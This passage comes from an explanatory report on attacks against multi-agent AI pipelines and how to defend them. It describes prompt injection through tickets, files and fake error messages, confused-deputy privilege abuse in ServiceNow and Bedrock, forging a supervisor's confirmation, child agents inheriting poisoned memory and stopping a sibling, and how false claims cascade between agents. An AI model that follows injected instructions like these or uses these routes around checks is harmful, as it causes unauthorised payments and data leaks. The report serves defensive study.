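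The main experiment consisted of 1,440 runs on Qwen3-8B, a small model. The table gives the share of runs in which the system carried out a decision that broke a requirement.

| Form of handoff | No interference | Shortened | Rewritten in transit | False tool result | False note to merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Structured list | 56.2% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
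| Structured list, model as checker | 18.8% | 16.7% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned manifest, checked by code | 14.6% | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest, checked by code | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest with perfect contents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the three attacks, signed manifests cut unsafe decisions to 9.0%, from 69.4% with a structured list. Signed and unsigned manifests produced identical results except when an attacker rewrote the handoff in transit, so in all other cases the improvement came from checking the decision in code. When the rewritten manifest was unsigned, the code enforced the attacker's substituted requirement.

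The safer systems mostly refused to act. Without interference, signed manifests and structured lists each led to a correct, completed decision in 43.8% of runs, and the signed version took no action in another 39.6%. When the relay rewrote the handoff, the signed version refused to act in 97.9% of runs and completed none correctly. For the retailer, refusing is much better than paying a forged refund, but an attacker who controls the message broker could still block every legitimate refund.

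The code caught 78.7% of the 61 faulty decisions, and a model checking the same decisions caught 59.0%. The model also raised more false alarms. Code can only check requirements that reduce to a formula, such as "refund no more than the price paid", so it can't check one like "refund if the kettle arrived damaged".

Signed manifests made two further models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, break requirements more often when nobody interfered with the handoff. The rates rose from 2.8% and 8.3% of runs with a structured list to 11.1% and 16.7%, because the orchestrator sometimes misread a requirement and the code then enforced the mistake. In 8 of 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable manifest. Signing still stopped every rewritten handoff, whereas structured lists let through 83.3% for gpt-oss-20b and 100% for gemma-4-12b. For models that already follow the requirements, a signed manifest is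 therefore useful mainly if someone could realistically intercept the messages.

### One line before the signature

For the last row of the table, the researchers filled in the manifests correctly themselves. Unsafe decisions fell to zero, which suggested that the remaining danger came from how the orchestrator read the request. To test this, they added one line to the orchestrator's input text that withdrew a requirement, reworded it or told the orchestrator to leave it out.

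| Model | Unsafe decisions with signed manifests, before | After adding one line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In each of these unsafe decisions after the injection, the manifest was already wrong when the software signed it. Discarding invented quotations didn't help, because the attacker's line really was in the text the orchestrator received.

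An attacker needs no special access to do this to the retailer. The customer writes the request, so a dishonest customer can add a line before anything is signed. If the front agent extracted the refund rules from his message, he could write that the 30-day limit no longer applies to him.

The researchers then designed a gate that inspects each manifest before signing. It mainly checks the request for words such as "must" that no item in the manifest covers, and refuses to sign if it finds any. On the recorded runs, it blocked all 76 unsafe decisions that the added lines had caused. It also refused many honest requests: 45.8% with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b. However, only 4 of the 22 honest requests refused with Qwen3-8B would otherwise have produced a correct result. Of the rest, 7 would have ended in an unsafe decision and 11 in no action.

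Chen and colleagues stress that the perfect blocking rate is a best case. The attacks came from three fixed templates, and the researchers took some of the gate's word lists from the same templates. An attacker who paraphrased, or who kept the original sentence but changed a number in the formula, might get through. The study is also limited as evidence about real companies because every task was synthetic and tiny, the three main models have between 8 and 20 billion parameters, and the only commercial model was a low-cost version of GPT-5.6 tried on 12 tasks. Larger models might extract requirements more accurately or resist the added line, but the researchers did not test this.

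The retailer could make its handoffs safer without waiting for a better extractor. The front agent could pass on the customer's exact words, labelled as such, while ordinary software adds the order details and the customer's identity from the login. A manager who grants an exception would record it in the order system, and the payment software would check for that record before paying any late refund. The words "refund approved" in a message would then have no effect, whether the customer invented them, the front agent's model produced them by shortening what the customer wrote, or someone inserted them at the broker.

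## Delegated authority: how a weak agent reaches a powerful one

The words "refund approved" can cost the retailer money only because the refunds agent can issue payments and acts on what the front agent writes. Neither the customer nor the front agent can operate the payment software, but together they can get $48 out of it without any component exceeding its permissions.

### Hardy's confused deputy

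*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an accident of this kind at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

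The compiler's code had been correct until Tymshare added the extra permission. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way of stating which one it was using. The refunds agent is in the same position:

| | Hardy's compiler | The refunds agent |
|---|---|---|
| Power of its own | Writing to its home directory | Refunding up to $200 |
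| What the user supplies | The name of an output file | A claim that a manager approved a late refund |
| What the software checks | Whether the compiler may write there | Whether the amount is within the limit |
| What nobody checks | Whether the user may write there | Whether a manager approved the refund |

Hardy considered making the compiler check file names, but users sometimes had good reason to write to other directories, and someone would have had to update the check for every new sensitive file. His solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user without access to the bills would have had no such reference to give the compiler. Similarly, the retailer's order system could issue a permission to refund one particular order.

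Agents make the problem harder to find and fix. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents' decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, that authority passes through many people and programs, and that the hostile request arrives inside an email or document. Because the decisions are probabilistic, a message that fools the refunds agent today may fail tomorrow, whereas Hardy could have reproduced his accident by retyping the same file name.

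### Identity, credential and authority

An agent's identity is who it is. Its credential, such as a secret key, determines what it can technically do. Its authority is what someone has permitted it to do, for whom and for which task. When the refunds agent issues a refund for the 45-day-old kettle, the payment software identifies the agent correctly, and the agent's key is valid for any refund up to $200. But the agent lacks authority, because nobody at the retailer agreed to a late refund.

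*Authorization Architectures* describes the same gap in a chain of agents. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read access. One email contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning the read-only limit, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The credential identifies the caller to the payment service but doesn't show that the request began in a stranger's email.

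*DelegateGuard* (2026) identifies the root cause as delegation that gives a subtask more authority than it needs and lets it keep that authority too long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the attack depends on the receiving agent treating the request as authorized, and that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists credential theft as a separate problem. If someone copies the refunds agent's key, the retailer can issue a new one. A new key doesn't stop a confused deputy attack, because the legitimate agent is already using its own key.

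Popular software for building agents leaves authorization checks to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its amount and recipient, is allowed. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the account number had the right format. Developers can add the missing check, and the audit doesn't show how many companies have left it out.

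The choice of model affects how often such a check would be needed. Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion test of 27 models in which injected text presented an unauthorised action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind suited to high-volume work, attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual models varied widely and the test took place in a sandbox, but a retailer that chooses a cheap model for its busiest agent should expect more such attempts.

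One apparent remedy is to let an agent do only what its user could do. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy on this basis. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of a person or agent and a resource, the failure occurs when the agent accesses a resource such that

(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

The paper's example is an employee who asks for everyone's salary and gets it because the agent can read the personnel database. The definition works well there but is too broad for refunds, because no customer is allowed to operate the payment software and so every honest refund also meets the definition. The retailer gave the refunds agent this power so that it could act for people who lack it, so the retailer has to set conditions on its use. The definition also misses attacks in which the user has all the necessary permissions but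 somebody else wrote the malicious text.

### ServiceNow's discoverable agents

ServiceNow's software handles support tickets and other internal work for large companies, and its AI agents are called Now Assist. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how a user with few permissions could use these agents to read a confidential ticket:

1. The user, who could create tickets but not read other people's, put an instruction in the description of a new one. It directed any agent reading the ticket to copy in the text of the confidential ticket, and to find another agent if it couldn't do this itself.
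2. An administrator asked an agent that categorises tickets to process the new one.
3. The categorising agent could only read and summarise, but the platform found it a colleague that could edit records.
4. The second agent copied the confidential text into the new ticket, where the user could read it.

By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction, so the agents had the administrator's permissions throughout. The administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket, so the access check passed. The first agent was weak only because its tools were limited. The attack does not meet the formal definition of a confused deputy given above, because the user who started the task had the permission, but it fits Hardy's account, because the agents used the administrator's authority to carry out someone else's request. In other tests, AppOmni got agents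 to give an attacker the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

Three defaults let the first agent find the second. Both language models that ServiceNow offered for these conversations supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and other agents on its team could discover each published agent. The retailer's policy agent can only answer the front agent, but under settings like these, a planted kettle review might lead the policy agent to call the refunds agent directly.

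ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the tests, but AppOmni doesn't explain why it failed to stop the attack. The text may have looked harmless because it requested actions an administrator could legitimately have ordered. No later check tested whether whoever wrote the instruction was allowed to read the copied ticket.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni reports no reasoning from ServiceNow, but this can reasonably be called a configuration choice. Agents are supposed to work together and use the permissions of the person they serve. Customers can put agents in separate teams and require a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. The attack works only if those tools run without approval, and a setting that makes supervised tools run without it is off by default.

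The case for calling it a vulnerability is that a user obtained data that the access rules denied them, partly through defaults that administrators often don't know about. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it benefits from alarming customers, but its argument about the defaults seems right to the extent that a safe setup requires customers to undo groupings they never chose. ServiceNow is harder to blame for unsupervised tools if the customer switched them on. The label also determines who has to act, because ServiceNow would fix a vulnerability for everyone, whereas each customer has to find and correct its own configuration.

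### From the chat window to a specialist's tools

The ServiceNow attacker had to wait for an administrator. Unit 42 needed only the chat window in its test of Amazon Bedrock. It used a sample application from Amazon that gives advice on energy use, with a supervisor and three specialists. The attack had four stages:

1. **Finding the routing mode.** The researchers sent a message designed to produce one reply if the supervisor handled it and another if a router passed it straight to a specialist.
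2. **Finding the specialists.** The supervisor's instructions told it not to reveal its agents or tools. The researchers asked for a general account of what its collaborators could do, and the answers let them infer each one's job.
3. **Reaching a specialist.** In supervisor mode, they told the supervisor to forward their text without changing it. In routing mode, they worded the message to match the chosen specialist's subject.
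4. **Using its tools.** The solar panel agent had a tool for creating tickets about faults it couldn't resolve. The researchers got it to create a fraudulent ticket for a refund and free credits, and the log showed that the tool had received the exact text they supplied.

The supervisor's instructions gave little protection because each request resembled its normal work, which includes explaining what a service can do and forwarding customers' problems. Keeping the specialists secret would be a weak defence because a customer of the retailer could similarly ask what kinds of help are available, learn that one agent handles refunds, and then ask the front agent to pass on a message word for word.

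Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock itself. All the agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier v1 with default prompts, and the researchers had left off Bedrock's optional guardrail and its pre-processing step. Turning on the guardrail against prompt attacks stopped every attack they demonstrated. The researchers give no success rates, so their test shows that the attacks can work but not how often. They also tested the guardrail on attacks they had already written, which are easier to stop than those of an attacker who adapts.

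### BodySnatcher, a failure of identity

In January 2026, AppOmni published a more serious attack on ServiceNow, which it named BodySnatcher, in which the platform failed to identify who was giving the instructions.

ServiceNow lets outside services, such as a company's chat software, pass messages to its chatbot. New connections for AI agents authenticated these services with the same secret for every ServiceNow customer. Anyone who had the secret could supply an employee's email address, and ServiceNow would treat their messages as that employee's without asking for a password or second proof of identity.

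AppOmni considers these two faults fairly minor on their own. An attacker could send support staff a message in a colleague's name but wouldn't see the reply. The AI agents made the impersonation dangerous because ServiceNow shipped one that could create records of almost any kind, and the attacker could run it through the same connection. Posing as an administrator, AppOmni's researcher had the agent create an account and give it full privileges. The researcher then reset the account's password and logged in.

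The agent's record-creating tool was in supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before each step. The attacker couldn't see the request, but could wait a few seconds and send the confirmation, again as the administrator. Having people supervise powerful tools therefore offers less protection unless the system verifies who is confirming. If the retailer wants an employee to approve refunds above $200, the employee should do so from a separate login, because a "yes" in the conversation could come from whoever asked for the refund.

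In BodySnatcher, the agent followed an instruction from someone the platform had identified as an administrator, as it was meant to, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the attack. Proper authentication would have stopped it, but would not have helped in the earlier ServiceNow case, where the platform identified everyone correctly.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared credentials and removing the powerful agent. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

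### What a new agent inherits

The pipelines discussed so far have a fixed set of agents, but some software lets an agent create others while it works. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, studied what a new agent receives from its parent. They assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent and asked how far the damage could spread. Their main subject was OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, in which they demonstrated four flaws:

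| Flaw | Demonstration |
|---|---|
| A new agent can inherit the parent's whole memory | The researchers told the main agent to read a certain file whenever it saw the word "popcorn". A new agent, created to tell jokes about history, did the same. |
| A new agent gets tools its job doesn't require | One made a disguised program executable, ran it and set it to start at every login. |
| Agents don't learn of each other's later changes | The main agent recorded a shared file as safe while another agent was changing its contents to "compromised". |
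| An agent can stop its siblings | An agent that reported Bitcoin prices shut down another that was tracking them, because a message told it to. |

The first flaw lets one injection reach every descendant of the agent that read it, provided that each parent passes on its full memory. The third flaw makes the injection hard to remove, because cleaning a parent's memory does not change the copies its existing children hold. Suppose that during a kettle recall, the retailer's front agent creates a temporary agent for each complaint, and the front agent's context includes a customer's invented rule that recalled kettles qualify for double refunds. Deleting the rule from the front agent's context would not remove it from the temporary agents already at work.

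An agent can keep its authority after the purpose for it has ended. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after someone has terminated their supervisor. It recommends that a change in permissions interrupt work in progress, since a check at the start of a long task can't account for later changes.

Cai and colleagues repeated the demonstrations with models from five more suppliers: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The flaws appeared with all five, and they conclude that the framework is at fault and that changing the model wouldn't help. This is good evidence for a shared cause, but the researchers report no success rates, so a stronger model might still resist more often. They had also switched on command-line access for OpenClaw, which made the second flaw more damaging.

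Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, were harder to exploit. They create only task-specific agents, which start from instructions written for their role, so a child agent inherits less. The demonstration in which one agent stopped its sibling doesn't apply to them. But neither framework formally limits an agent's tools to those its role requires. Cai and colleagues attribute their greater resistance to missing features, which the developers might add later.

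### Control-flow hijacking

An orchestrator decides which agent to call next partly from reports on how the work is going. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked these reports. In the simplest version of their attack, which they call control-flow hijacking:

1. A user asks to see the contents of a file.
2. The orchestrator sends an agent that can read files but not run them.
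3. The file contains a fake error message, which claims that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program.
4. The reading agent reports this as the result of its attempt.
5. The orchestrator tries to solve the problem by having another agent run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

The request starts in a stranger's file but reaches the orchestrator as a status report from one of its own agents. At the retailer, a courier's delivery remark might claim that an order record is locked until the refund goes through. If the orders agent reported this as an error, the front agent might request the refund to unlock the record.

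The researchers tested three open-source frameworks with models from 2024. The table shows how often a malicious web page led the system to run the attacker's code. The last column gives the rate for ordinary injected instructions taken from earlier research.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
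| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | – |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The paper gives averages of 45% to 64% per orchestrator, but the model rates in the table average 48.5% to 76.5%, so the overall figures are best treated as approximate. Either way, the difference from ordinary injection is large. A system that does well on a standard injection test may still be vulnerable to a fake error.

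One agent's refusal didn't always protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on a system with access control. An orchestrator directed one agent that queried a staff database and another that sent email. The database agent could see private data only when a privileged user made the request. The attacker put instructions in a public table and waited, much as in the ServiceNow case. When a privileged user's question caused the database agent to retrieve the planted text, the agent fetched employees' social security numbers, and its answer led the orchestrator to have the email agent send them to the attacker.

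The researchers ran 3,000 trials on each of five models and counted an attack as successful only if the intended data reached the intended address. At least one version of the attack succeeded against every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Some versions worked without the attacker knowing how the database was organised. The models are no longer current, and a model vulnerable to one version did not necessarily fail often.

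*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) compares ways to attack a test system of six agents. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, attacks through messages between agents in 31%, manipulating the orchestrator in 28%, and direct injection in 19%. Attacks on the orchestrator did the most damage per success because it controls the other agents. These results come from one system, and the ranking could differ in a pipeline with different tools.

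### Strong models that rely on weaker readers

More recent models resist explicit commands much better, but they can still act on false evidence from a weaker agent. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this in two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers planted forged records among genuine ones and asked questions about fictional events. In Claude Code, Opus 5 either searched the files itself or sent the cheaper Haiku 4.5 to do so. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol did the same with GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how often, across 180 questions, the strong model gave the forger's answer.

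| Product and forgery | Strong model searches | Weaker agent searches | Equally strong agent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false note by a senior archivist | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several kinds of forgery together | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, false correction notice | 31 | 128 | – |
| Codex, false note by a senior archivist | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several kinds of forgery together | 99 | 122 | – |
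| Codex, false correction notice | 172 | 180 | – |

Explicit instructions to the agent failed wherever the researchers tried them, and the successful forgeries contained only false information. In the two rows for the archivist's note, delegation to an equally strong agent caused almost no errors, so the errors there seem to come mainly from the weaker reader. Each forgery had two clues that it was fake, a date earlier than the record it supposedly corrected and a missing reference line. In the runs with several kinds of forgery, Opus 5 detected the missing provenance all 180 times when it read the files itself, while Haiku's summaries mentioned it in only 96.

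Wang and Mannby's table doesn't fully support their conclusion that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. Codex's strong model accepted the correction notice in 172 of 180 cases without a weaker model's influence. When the researchers removed both clues from that notice, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 cases, so a careful agent helps only if the forgery contains clues it can detect. The agents only answered questions, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have paid out money.

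Strong orchestrators also checked less when they delegated. With several kinds of forgery present, Opus 5 averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it did the searching itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where a single search could verify a claim. Wang and Mannby suggest that orchestrators check less because delegating gives them no occasion to, though they haven't tested this directly. If they are right, the retailer should let the refunds agent look up the order and any recorded exception itself before it pays, even when the front agent has already summarised them.

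## Cascades: how one altered message spreads and how it is stopped

An agent that believes a false report can repeat it to every agent it briefs. A cascade is a chain in which one agent's altered output changes what later agents do, so that the effect outgrows or outlasts its entry point. Suppose a fake notice in the retailer's knowledge base announces that the refund window is now 365 days instead of 30. Four kinds of harm can follow:

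- Transmission: the policy agent reports the false rule to the front agent, which passes it to the refunds agent.
- Amplification: each step affects more agents, customers or decisions than the last.
- Persistence: the rule stays in the case notes after someone deletes the notice.
- Loss of service: the agents stop doing useful work. Yang and colleagues cite CORBA, an attack in which blocked agents cause others to block, but they found little other direct evidence of this harm.

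These harms can occur separately. A false rule can pass down a chain of agents without spreading to more of them at each step, and a note can sit in a file for months before anyone reads it.

### A toy model of spread

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each handoff passes on a false claim with probability *p*, independently of the others. The claim then survives *n* handoffs with probability *p*^*n*. If *p* is 0.7, about a third of false claims survive three handoffs (0.7³ = 0.343).

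If each affected agent briefs *b* others, the expected number of newly affected agents is multiplied by *bp* at each step. With *b* = 3 and *p* = 0.7, *bp* is 2.1, and one affected agent leads to about nine new ones at the third step. If *bp* is below 1, the cascade tends to die out. A company can lower *bp* by having agents brief fewer others or by making each agent less likely to repeat a false claim.

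Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) measured *b* and *p* separately in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They ran six copies of Grok 4.3, gave one a false answer to a question about a fictional situation, and varied how many neighbours each agent could message.

| Neighbours per agent (*b*) | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted the claim (*p*) | Newly affected agents in the first step (*bp*) | Share of the other five agents ever affected |
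|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 33.3% |

The first-step figures come from 36 tasks and the last column from 12. The false report's final reach stayed at one third because of the experiment's design. Each agent had its own source with a stated reliability rating, and the false report was rated 0.80. Only two of the six sources were rated lower, and the model followed the ratings in all 420 decisions. The false report stopped spreading once it had reached every agent with a lower-rated source, so the fifth neighbour made no difference to its final reach. The experiment confirms that extra links create extra exposure, but it doesn't show how readily agents accept false reports when they aren't given ratings.

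Niu and colleagues also prove that extra links don't always speed up the early spread. If each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours, doubling the number of neighbours halves its influence on each, and the growth factor stays the same. This doesn't help the retailer much, because its front agent can send the same false rule in full to every specialist.

### Where the toy model breaks

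The retailer has only five agents, so growth by a factor of 2.1 cannot continue for long. Its cascades would grow mainly by affecting more customers over time. For example, one false rule can affect every refund request the policy agent answers that week.

Handoffs are also not independent. If the policy agent drops the source of a claim, every later agent reads a version that sounds more certain, and agents that share a model may all react to it in the same way. If each handoff has a 0.7 probability of passing the claim on, the claim survives three independent handoffs with probability 0.343, but survives with probability 0.7 if the handoffs always succeed or fail together.

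The probability *p* varies with the agent, the task and the wording, and the claim can change as agents pass it on. For example, one careless summary can turn a notice about kettles into a rule about all goods. Agents can also reject a claim they previously accepted, or accept it only after hearing it from several others.

An expected value is a poor guide to any single run. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim. With a growth factor of 0.64, below the threshold, 4.6% of runs produced an outbreak. With a factor of 1.20, only 19.6% did, because most cascades died out by chance before they became large.

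### Why two checkers may be little better than one

Suppose the retailer has two models check every refund decision, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% get past both. If they always fail on the same cases, 10% get through and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, with a miss rate *m* and an error correlation *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

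*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation in models judging which of two answers was better. It averaged 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. At that correlation, the retailer's two checkers would let through about 6% of bad decisions. Using models from different companies gave little protection, since frontier models from different providers shared errors about as much as three Google models did.

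The researchers also calculated how many independent judges each group was equivalent to. For *n* judges with an average correlation *ρ*, the number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). The table shows their results on 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Worth this many independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small open-weight models | 63% | 3.75 | 60.3% |
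| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The six frontier models and five open-weight judges | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Adding weaker models to the six frontier models made the group more accurate and its errors more independent, but three good judges with highly correlated errors still did best on this test. The mixed group did best on a set of safety questions, where the frontier models were less accurate. A company should test its checkers together on cases with known answers, because it cannot tell how many errors they share from their individual accuracy or the number of suppliers.

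Models also share errors on ordinary multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors.

There is some evidence on the other side. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three frontier models checked whether agents' work met a list of requirements, and the overlap between their errors averaged only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. Those overlaps could still be well above chance, depending on how often each model was wrong. For example, two independent checkers that each err in 10% of cases would share only about 5% of their combined errors. The tasks also required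 longer judgements, which may give models more ways to make different errors.

Checkers whose errors are otherwise unrelated can still fail together if they rely on the same source. If both of the retailer's checkers look up the refund window in the same knowledge base, both will read the fake notice. The second checker is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as a refund rule that only the finance department can edit.

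### Prompt Infection and the effect of network shape

Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration of a cascade of injected instructions in *Prompt Infection*. They wrote an instruction that told each agent to carry out a task and copy the instruction into its output, where the next agent read it. They tested it on pipelines running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which the first agent read a malicious email, PDF or web page.

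Copying mattered most when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation. In those pipelines, an instruction that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying version did, though its success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the whole history. But when agents shared the history and the attacker wanted to steal data, the non-copying version did better in longer pipelines, because having to copy the instruction complicated an already difficult task.

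Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town whose inhabitants, all running GPT-4o, met in random pairs. The instruction reached everyone in an average of 4.7 turns with 10 inhabitants and about 11 turns with 50. The spread was nearly exponential at first, then slowed as fewer unaffected inhabitants remained. It spread this way only when the instruction also got the model to rate it as an important memory. Otherwise, the number of affected inhabitants soon fell to zero, so in this simulation the spread depended on the instruction staying in memory.

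The models are old, and current ones resist explicit instructions much better. Lee and Tiwari found that the proposed defence, labelling text that came from another agent, was inadequate alone but effective when combined with others.

Later experiments tested how the shape of the network affects the spread of false answers. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) took 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly, then made one agent give a wrong answer. The group's final answer changed most often when every agent could read every other agent's output. Removing links until only a chain remained reduced this effect by up to 19%.

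The spread of false claims depends on how the links are arranged as well as how many there are. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), false claims spread least in rings and most in networks with a few highly connected hubs, more than in fully connected ones. A hub, such as the retailer's front agent, passes what it receives to a large part of the network.

### From Spark to Fire

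Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, combined a model of spread with attacks on six popular frameworks and a defence. Their model tracks the probability *s*ᵢ that agent *i* has adopted a false claim. In each round, that probability becomes

(1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − *βs*ⱼ)],

where the product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The recovery rate *δ* is the chance that an agent drops a claim it had adopted, and *β* is the chance that one affected agent persuades a reader. If *β* is 0.5 and two agents repeat the claim, the reader adopts it with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Hearing it twice is worse than hearing it once, which the toy model ignores.

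When few agents have adopted the claim, the model predicts that the claim will spread if *βρ(A)* > *δ*. The spectral radius, *ρ(A)*, is calculated from the table of who reads whom and plays a similar role to *b* in the toy model. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a hub with four workers.

For a one-way chain, though, *ρ(A)* is 0, so this test never predicts growth. Yet false claims reached nearly every agent in the chains that Xie and colleagues tested. Each agent in a chain briefs only one other, so the number of new adoptions never multiplies, but a claim can still pass down the chain. With *β* at 0.92, as in their fitted chain, it usually gets through four agents. A low score on the growth test therefore doesn't mean a short pipeline is safe. Xie and colleagues call the test a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

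The model's *β* and *δ* values were chosen to best match an experiment in which five agents passed on a meaningless codeword for five rounds. The match was close, but the experiment tested whether agents copy a message, not whether they believe it. On logs of real attacks, the model was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

#### How errors spread in six frameworks

The researchers next put an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's standing instructions in each framework. Every agent eventually adopted the notice in five of the six frameworks, and 89.2% of agents did in LangChain. Some teams included a reviewer, but it didn't stop the notice from spreading. Standing instructions carry the developer's authority, so these figures measure how far an error can spread once accepted, not how easily a customer could introduce one.

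In the two frameworks with a hub, an error that began at the hub reached all agents, while one that began with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A false policy is therefore most dangerous once the retailer's front agent has accepted it.

Later corrections left more to repair. A correction at step 2 came after one round of contaminated work, and one at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. Xie and colleagues call this "consensus inertia", but their measure counts how much wrong text had accumulated, which almost has to grow with delay. It doesn't test whether agents become less likely to accept a correction.

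The attacker inserted one false message per run and had no access to the standing instructions. Its false claim appeared as a plain statement, a matter of company compliance, or an urgent security warning. An attack succeeded if the false claim ended up in the final product. The ranges below cover three kinds of task, with 60 runs for each.

| Framework | Who reads whom | Plain claim | Compliance | Security warning |
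|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | At most 3.3% | 85.0–96.7% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 5.0–46.7% | 98.3–100% | 76.7–96.7% |
| AutoGen | Everyone reads everyone | At most 5.0% | 95.0–100% | 98.3–100% |
| CAMEL | Everyone reads everyone | At most 5.0% | 100% | 98.3–100% |
| CrewAI | Hub and workers | At most 3.3% | 31.7–51.7% | 33.3–46.7% |
| LangGraph | Hub and workers | At most 11.7% | 100% | 98.3–100% |

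Official-sounding wording affected whether attacks succeeded far more than network shape did. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a hub, but CrewAI resisted roughly half to two thirds of the disguised attacks and LangGraph almost none. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to how the frameworks coordinate and route work.

#### A family tree for claims

Their defence sits between the agents and keeps a lineage graph, a record of each claim, its source and the claims it supports or contradicts. It works in four steps:

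1. A model breaks each outgoing message into single claims.
2. A small classifier compares each claim with those already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from them, blocks claims that contradict them, and marks the rest as uncertain.
3. Depending on the setting, the system checks none of the uncertain claims, only those from influential agents, or all of them. The settings are called Speed, Balanced and Strict.
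4. If a message contains a blocked claim, the system returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version.

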